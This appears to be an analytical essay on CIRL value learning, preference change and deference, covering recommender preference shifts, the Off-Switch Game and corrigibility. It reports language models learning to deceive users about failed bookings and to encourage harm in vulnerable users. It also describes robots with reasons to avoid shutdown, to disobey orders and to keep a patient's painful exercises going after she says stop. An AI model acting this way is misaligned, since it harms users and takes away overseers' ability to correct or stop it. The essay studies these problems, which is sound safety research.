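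Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists, because it would require a uniquely correct way of weighing a person's tastes at different times. The failure of their eight definitions is some evidence that no such function exists, but another definition might succeed. They also consider the sum of rewards over time, which someone might defend as obviously correct. Using the sum assumes that a point of reward means the same to Bob before and after his conversion. It also gives both the original and the converted Bob a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could raise his penalty for exposure until the sum no longer favored conversion, the converted Bob could raise his reward in response, and the exaggeration would continue indefinitely.

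Carroll and colleagues also argue that designers couldn't find the true function even if it existed. Designers could try to correct the feedback people give, but they would need a complete account of how it departs from true preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't supply one. The alternative is to put the person into a state in which she would answer without bias, but the philosopher Roderick Firth, who described an ideal observer in 1952, thought that the observer would have to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her at the time. The method would almost certainly give different answers if it were used on the same person 80 years apart.

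This definition makes change very common. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want the assistant to serve her another, and a simple learning method may record this as a new reward function, though hardly anyone would say that her preferences about food have changed. CIRL could treat her hunger as part of the world state. Carroll and colleagues agree that changes in hunger and beliefs should generally not count as reward changes, but they argue that separating these from changes in preferences also requires a judgement about what matters, too. Their point about access is a convincing warning to designers, but it is a weaker objection to the welfare reading, on which θ can exist and stay fixed even if nobody finds a reliable way to measure it.

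### Trained systems that influence people

Recommender systems are a natural place to look for such effects, since they choose what people see and get more reward when people click. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and an item was worth more to the user the closer it lay to that direction. Users' tastes gradually shifted towards those they expected the system to satisfy well, given what it had shown them so far. Users whose tastes lay in two regions of the circle also chose less randomly, so the system could get more reward from users who had moved there.

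A myopic recommender maximised engagement at the next step only, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long term. The long-term recommender moved users strongly away from their original tastes and concentrated them in one region. The myopic one had a similar but weaker effect. The table gives average total scores over 1,000 runs, measured by three different tastes. The last column uses the taste that users would have developed if shown random items, which the researchers used as a stand-in for having no recommender.

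| Recommender | By current taste | By initial taste | By taste after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest of the three on engagement, the measure companies usually track, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial tastes. Training on all three scores (real-time, initial and natural shifts reward) reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the ordinary long-term system, but removed most of the harm as measured by the initial and natural shifts rewards. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues present this compromise as a way of hedging between definitions of value.

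They also tried to do this without observing anyone's tastes. They trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen, to simulate how users would respond to a new recommender. A penalised system trained in this simulation scored 5.48 by current taste and 5.61 by initial taste when they tested it on the original users. Training the network required an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, so the problem of telling preferences from mistakes remains. The researchers also designed the environment so that a long-term system would benefit from shifting tastes, and they say that not all real settings will be like this. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a recommender that acts on such an incentive, but it provides little evidence of how often real recommenders do so.

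Language models can learn to influence the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, over repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations that resembled therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

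In another version, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing unusual. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations worked better. But in the booking task, the original model switched from lying about bookings to a subtler strategy of talking users out of making them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

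Most of these cases do not involve a change in θ. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the booking users still wanted a ticket but had a false belief about whether they had one. The closest case to a change in θ is a set of conversations in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, many more users went ahead, and they later rated the model higher because they had enjoyed the experience. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, because they had specified that users would enjoy the result. They also found that the models' written reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. So training a system to talk about users' welfare would not show that its θ stands for their welfare.

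These systems maximised ratings, so the experiments show what can happen when a designer uses a person's reactions as the goal, which is close to using real-time or final reward. They don't show that a CIRL robot would manipulate anyone, because a CIRL robot never receives its reward and only infers it.

There is less evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues point to a user study by Wen and others, also from 2024, in which models trained on human feedback became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some used a model without personalisation, some a model that drew on their earlier conversations, and some a model that had their answers to an intake survey. Several changes in how people dealt with the models came mainly from repeated use,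 but personalisation did affect people's attitudes and behaviour in seeking advice and sharing information.

The study's result matters for any definition that compares a person with how she would have been without the system. If repeated use has effects of its own, an unpersonalised version of the same system is a poor baseline for that comparison. The study wasn't designed to measure whether a model changes what someone wants from life, and five days of advice is too short to show that.

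### Choosing for a later self

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. People faced this problem long before assistants were built, and philosophers have mostly asked what a person in Alice's position should do when she knows that her preferences will change. Their answers also apply to a machine that acts for her.

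In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discusses two theories of what it is rational for someone to do. On the present-aim theory, she should do what best achieves the aims she has now, without giving special weight to her later aims. On the self-interest theory, she should do what is best for her over her whole life, even if it conflicts with what she wants now. In the office, a robot that followed the woman's present aims would make the mixed batch. The self-interest theory can't be applied until "best for her" is defined. If it means satisfying whatever tastes she has at the time, the sales talk is the better choice. Parfit also doubted that anyone can judge a life from outside time, since every judgement is made at a particular moment in it.

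L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), considers experiences that change what a person cares about and that she can't properly imagine beforehand, such as having a first child. People normally compare options by how much they expect to value the results. Paul argues that this gives no rational basis for deciding whether to have such an experience, because the person doesn't know what the result will be like and will judge it by different standards. This is a direct objection to treating θ as a rule, known to the human, that maps her experiences to her tastes. She may know how she would respond to a sales talk, but she knows least about how she would respond to the experiences that would change her most.

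Richard Pettigrew is more hopeful. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person take a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose the woman in the office gives weight v to her present taste and 1−v to the taste she would have after the talk. The mixed batch is worth 50 by either taste. Ninety paperclips are worth 45v + 90(1−v), which is more than 50 whenever v is below 8/9. So she should accept the talk unless she gives her present taste at least eight times the weight of the new one.

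This answer is definite, but it depends on a common scale for the two tastes, as the robot's averaging over θ did, and on where v comes from. Carroll and colleagues worry that someone who chooses new weights at every decision will make inconsistent plans. For example, suppose she always gives a weight of 0.95 to her current taste. On Monday, 90 paperclips come to 47.25, so she plans to have the mixed batch whatever happens. On Tuesday, a colleague persuades her that only paperclips matter. Ninety paperclips now come to 87.75, and she abandons the plan. The weights may also double-count her concern for her future preferences, because her present preferences could already include it. Paul did not find the proposal convincing either.

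Some philosophers ask when it is acceptable to steer someone's choice. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. The sales talk passes this test easily, since she is delighted with her 90 paperclips. Pettigrew replied in 2022 that a nudge can change the standards people judge it by, and suggested that they should agree both before and after that it was beneficial. The sales talk fails this test because 45 is less than 50, while the truthful warning about the shredder might pass if she cared all along about what her colleagues can use. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's idea from a single nudge to everything a system does. The drawback of both is that a nudge towards exercise fails if Diana objects to it on the couch, however grateful she is later.

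### Addiction

Lucas Perry, interviewing Hadfield-Menell for the Future of Life Institute, asked what would happen if he got hooked on drugs and lost all his values while a machine kept assuming that each new choice brought it closer to what he wanted. Hadfield-Menell answered that describing the case this way already means taking the philosophical position that his values, not his beliefs, have changed.

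One could instead describe the same events as wireheading, the AI researchers' term for when a learning agent, such as a person, gets stuck on something that triggers its sense of reward directly. On this description, Perry's θ still includes his health, his work and his friends, but the drug has corrupted his estimate of what is worth doing. A robot should then trust his older choices more than his recent ones and keep the drug away from him. But Hadfield-Menell also said that wireheading is incredibly hard to distinguish from finding something one really likes. If Perry has found something he really likes, θ is again unchanged, but his recent choices are the best evidence about it and the robot should bring him more of the drug.

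If his values have changed, there are two values of θ, and the robot has to choose between them. If his θ is fixed, the robot has to decide whether his new behaviour reflects a discovery or corrupted judgement. Suppose a day on the drug is worth 10 to him in the first case and −20 in the second. The robot should bring him the drug only if the probability of a discovery is above two thirds. If he would take the drug every day in either case, watching him can't change that probability, as with the habit-forming news feed.

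Perry thought that a friend would have no trouble judging this case, because the addict is losing control, giving up everything else he values and shortening his life. Hadfield-Menell agreed, but pointed out that these are the friend's normative assumptions. They may well be correct, and the addict himself supports some of them if he keeps trying to quit or asks for help, but he gives them no such support if he is content with his new life.

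Separating beliefs from values would settle some cases. If the office robot falsely tells the woman that the staples are defective, she will ask for paperclips, and a designer can treat this as a change in her beliefs. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring outcomes by what a person would think of them if her beliefs were correct, so that a system gains nothing by deceiving her. But an addict may know exactly what the drug is doing to him and want it anyway. To keep θ fixed, a designer has to treat the craving as something that has happened to the addict, like an illness, and make it part of the world state. Treating the craving as a new preference would mean that θ has changed.

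## What each reading implies for deference

A robot that doubts its estimate of θ can leave a decision to the human, including the decision to switch it off. Whether it has a reason to defer depends on how uncertain it still is about θ, how much it would learn from the human's decision, and what θ stands for.

### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies deference in a CIRL game small enough to solve by hand. The robot moves first. It can take a planned action at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to her, and switching off is worth 0. She knows U and the robot does not, so U plays the role of θ.

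Suppose the office robot plans to throw out a cupboard of old stationery. Doing so is worth +10 to the woman with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, so acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If she never makes a mistake, she will allow the clear-out when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by waiting, which is the expected loss she prevents.

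Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This holds for the same reason as the theorem that free information never hurts a decision-maker. But the result depends on the human's decision being connected to U. If a coin flip decided whether the robot went ahead, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot should act at once.

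They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is how steeply this probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes the first term larger, as long as her decisions tend to follow U. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Their example of a case where this loss dominates is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it shouldn't offer him an off switch.

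Designers can't secure deference just by making the robot very unsure of U. In simulations, a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value for the human, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### How deference fades

Now suppose the woman decides wrongly with probability ε, both when the clear-out is good and when it is bad, and let p be the robot's probability that it is good. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − ε). When p is above one half, the robot therefore waits only if its own chance of being wrong, 1 − p, is greater than her chance, ε.

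At p = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, waiting is still much better than acting, at 5.5 against 2. But if the robot has learned enough about her to reach p = 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it throws out the stationery without asking. With a fixed θ and a steady supply of evidence, most robots will eventually act without asking on most questions.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows this happening over time. In its game, the human gives an order at each step, and the robot infers θ from her orders and decides whether to follow the latest one. The paper proves that the best robot earns at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if she is perfectly rational. In simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned θ, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. It could eventually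 add more value for a less reliable human, although it took longer to learn what she wanted.

She may decide sensibly on what she knows and still make a mistake because she lacks a fact that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) also raises this issue. But private information can also favour deference, when she is the one who has it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows her utility function exactly may lack some crucial fact. The office robot may know exactly how little she values old stationery but not that an auditor is coming to count it tomorrow, so it can still have a reason to ask her after it has learned θ.

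Asking also takes up her time. If each question lowers her reward by 1, the robot waits only when its chance of being wrong exceeds ε + 0.1, or 15% in this example. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on how small changes to the Off-Switch Game affect its result, notes that hardly anyone would want an assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug. The essay also considers a 100-round game in which the human responds to a bad proposal by telling the robot to shut down. The robot then has a reason to stay on, because it could use the other 99 rounds to find something she likes. Giving her a third reply, "wait", solves this problem, since she can then save "shut down" for cases where the robot has nothing better to offer.

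### If her judgement may have changed

Suppose p = 0.99, but there is a 10% chance that the woman has reversed her judgement of the clear-out since the robot collected its evidence. The probability that she now favours it is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892. Acting is worth 7.84 and waiting 8.42, so the robot waits again.

If a person's judgement has had a 10% chance of reversing, past evidence alone cannot make the robot more than 90% sure of it. The robot will therefore keep asking a person who errs 5% of the time, however long it has observed her, provided that asking is little trouble. If the 10% chance builds up evenly over a month, a robot that starts 99% sure can act without asking for about twelve days.

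On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Daniel Filan suggested to Hadfield-Menell that a robot learning from human behaviour will eventually learn all it can from that behaviour. Hadfield-Menell replied that this isn't necessarily true if preferences can drift. He added that if the designers had set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty really was gone, one arguably wouldn't need an off switch.

Drift gives the robot a reason to defer only if her current judgement is the one that counts. If the designer has told the robot to maximise reward under her initial θ, a later change of mind does not matter, and acting is still worth 9.8. Drift is also more plausible if θ stands for her preferences, which change, than if it stands for a standard of welfare, which may not. A robot that had fully learned a fixed standard would have no reason of this kind to ask again.

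A designer could make the robot assume drift as a precaution. If the woman's judgement is stable, the loss is 0.4 per decision, the difference between 9.8 and 9.4. If her judgement has a 10% chance of reversing and the robot ignores this, the loss is 0.58. The precaution looks much better when a mistake would lose far more than 10.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that uncertainty about θ is the wrong foundation for deference. His argument, the problem of fully updated deference, is that an uncertain robot can do better than leave the decision to the human by learning what she wants and then acting on that itself. In the stationery example at p = 0.6, waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5, but a robot that could first learn U itself would expect 6. Once the robot has learned all it can, it no longer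 has a reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may already have a reason to avoid being switched off before then.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a related limit of their model, in which the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. They wrote that a robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to keep itself running, learn from those sources and decide afterwards.

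This matters mainly because the robot can end up with the wrong θ. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with a machine that will fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only which colour people like. People can tell it their favourite colour, but nothing they do will make it consider that they don't want the paperclips.

The same article printed an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. Russell objected that the machine could be certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a prior probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. People might want to stop it from observing, so the Off-Switch Game also applies there, unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. Russell also argued that if the prior left out the true goal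 but included one that gave people 99.9% of the value, people would probably still do far better than without help.

Yudkowsky answered that the machine doesn't need to be certain to stop deferring. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence worth collecting, and then it maximises the average over the goals it still considers possible. He believes that under any learning rule anyone can currently state, this average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two mainly disagree about whether a machine could end up with a model of human goals that nobody can correct.

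Russell's reply is convincing if the prior is broad enough. But a goal that leaves out one small thing may not deliver 99.9% of the value, as with the coffee robot whose objective omitted the law. However, Yudkowsky asserts without proving that every available rule would fail this badly.

Drift is only a partial answer to the argument. A robot can't finish learning a θ that keeps changing, but if it can easily observe each change, it still has no need to leave the decision to her. Uncertainty can also last because her behaviour fits more than one goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that if an action is optimal under two goals, seeing a perfectly rational human take it may leave the robot unsure which goal is hers. Two values of θ might both fit every ordinary order she gives and differ only in emergencies. The robot would then have a reason to consult her in an emergency, provided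 both values were in its parameter space.

### Features missing from the model

An incomplete parameter space can make a robot disobey even before it has learned much. Suppose the woman orders the office robot to make 40 paperclips and 40 staples from recycled wire, when it could make 50 of each from ordinary wire. She cares which wire it uses, but the robot's reward function counts only paperclips and staples. Making 40 of each is worse than making 50 of each at every θ between 0 and 1, so the robot treats her order as a mistake and makes 50 of each, even if this is the first order she has given it.

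Milli and colleagues simulated robots with too few features and robots with too many. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but they eventually learned when disobedience would help. If the office robot had a feature for the colour of the boxes, it would gradually learn that her orders didn't depend on it. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include extra features rather than risk leaving out ones that matter.

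Deference also depends on how the robot estimates θ. The robot can ignore its prior and use the value of θ that makes the human's orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that, if the size of θ is suitably bounded, this robot will follow her first order whenever some θ would make that order the best one. Misjudging how often she makes random errors also doesn't change its choices. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over its whole belief about θ, has neither guarantee.

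"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proposes a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. A robot with the right features should obey the first order it receives. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks how many of them it would have obeyed if each had been the first. If the share is well below 100%, it concludes that its model probably lacks a feature and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

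On AXRP, Filan said he was nervous about robots that calculate whether to defer, and preferred ones that simply defer. Hadfield-Menell thought the choice depends on how well the designers have identified the relevant features. The designers of a self-driving car may have done this well, and a passenger who suddenly has to take over may drive worse than the car. Where designers are less sure, he favours plain obedience, at least for a long initial period. Filan also asked whether a robot could tell an irrational order from one that reflects a feature it can't see. Hadfield-Menell said that in some cases it can't, unless someone supplies a further assumption about what counts as a reason. This is the same problem as separating preferences from mistakes, but here the answer affects who controls the robot.

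### Errors in the reward function and the prior

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers robots whose designers have made a programming error. In his example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot can carry out a plan worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, or take a safe action worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54.

A robot with this error expects at least 2 from the plan whichever value θ has, so an order to stop gives it no reason to stop. Convincing it that θ = 1 would only make it more inclined to carry out the plan. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games and loses 50 each time, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since the most anyone can win is 2, the expected value of the game is negative whatever the human does.

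If the robot is instead hard-coded to shut down on command, the human can get an average value of 0.9. She asks for the safe action, which a working robot provides, and shuts the robot down if it starts on the plan.

Carey writes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem with trivial changes to the example. In the office, suppose the robot starts with a 0.1% probability that the clear-out is bad, and the woman gives the wrong order 5% of the time, independently each time. Her first order to stop raises the probability to 1.9%, her second to 27% and her third to 87%, so the robot stops at the third. If the probability starts at exactly zero, the robot will never stop. It will also never stop if it attributes all her orders to a single mistaken belief, because repeating them gives it no new evidence.

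Hard-coding also has problems. A faulty robot that can foresee the shutdown command may have an incentive to avoid situations where she could give it. Rewarding shutdown enough to remove this incentive can make a working robot switch itself off. Carey therefore wants a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. He thinks such a system could fit within the CIRL framework. Its ability to stop the robot wouldn't depend on the robot's estimate of θ.

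### An order to stop

A woman is recovering from a knee operation, and a robot is bending her leg through painful exercises. She tells it to stop. The robot believes that if it does, her knee will stay stiff for years. Suppose that before she spoke, the robot was 90% sure that continuing was right, and that continuing is worth +10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, while stopping is worth 0.

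The designer reading allows unconditional deference but doesn't require it. The designer may intend the robot to stop whenever the patient says so, and R can then give a very low reward to continuing after an order to stop. The order then changes what the robot is supposed to do, whether or not the patient is right about her knee. But θ also has to be such that the robot gains nothing by discouraging her from giving the order. And a designer may intend something else, such as finishing every session the hospital has paid for.

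*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference a separate objective. It is one of five, including keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness and a limited reward for the agent's task, and they are ranked so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. Nayebi's first theorem states that, in one round of the partially observable off-switch game, such an agent is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. On the designer reading, the whole ranking could be part of θ. If θ covers only the task, deference no longer depends on θ.

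On the preference reading, the order is evidence of what she prefers, all things considered. Suppose she would say "stop" 95% of the time if she preferred to stop and 5% of the time if she preferred to go on. After hearing it, the robot's probability that she prefers to go on falls from 90% to about 32%. Continuing is now worth −3.6, so it stops. If it had started at 97%, the probability would have fallen only to 63% and it would have kept bending her knee. A second order, if independent of the first, would bring the probability down to about 8%, so she might have to tell the robot twice before it stopped.

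On the welfare reading, the order is weaker evidence, because pain can make people stop treatment that is good for them. Suppose she would say "stop" 60% of the time if continuing was good for her and 95% of the time if it was bad. The robot's probability that continuing is good for her falls only from 90% to 85%. Continuing is worth 7, so the robot has a reason to override her. Repeating the order adds little evidence if the same pain causes it each time.

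### The objection from paternalism

Overriding someone's choice for her own good is paternalism. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a competent adult's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do something or to prevent her from doing it. On this view, the robot wrongs the patient by continuing, even if it is right about her knee. The objection applies most directly to the welfare reading, but it also applies to a robot that overrides her because it thinks it knows her true preferences.

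On the welfare reading, a robot's uncertainty about a person's welfare protects her from being overridden only to the extent that she is a better judge of it than the robot. A defender of this reading can say that robots will rarely be confident about anyone's welfare because behaviour is poor evidence of it, but her orders are poor evidence for the same reason. If they are wrong about her welfare 40% of the time, the robot has a reason to override her once it is more than 60% sure of its own judgement.

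A more promising reply is that autonomy is part of welfare. If being overruled lowers her welfare by 15, the robot should stop even if it is certain about the knee, because continuing is worth 10 − 15 = −5. A person can likewise prefer that a machine obey her even when she is mistaken, which gives the preference reading the same protection. But if the knee were worth 20 instead of 10, the robot would carry on, which is unacceptable to anyone who thinks she has a right to stop it.

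The defender can also accept some paternalism. Few people object to the car that ignores the toddler. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), on robots in homes for the elderly, argues that a robot should "intelligently disobey" requests with harmful consequences, while respecting autonomy and suggesting an alternative where it can. One example is a resident with a mental condition who asks for a knife in the dining room. This argument supports letting a robot refuse to help with something dangerous. It gives much less support to a robot that keeps bending someone's leg after being told to stop, since a person can have a right to be left alone without having a right to a robot's help.

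Finally, a designer can let θ stand for welfare and still rank deference above it, as Nayebi does. The robot would warn the patient about her knee and then stop. She would lose the benefit of the exercises whenever she was wrong to stop. The designer would also still have to decide whose orders count, since the same rule would let the toddler stop the car.
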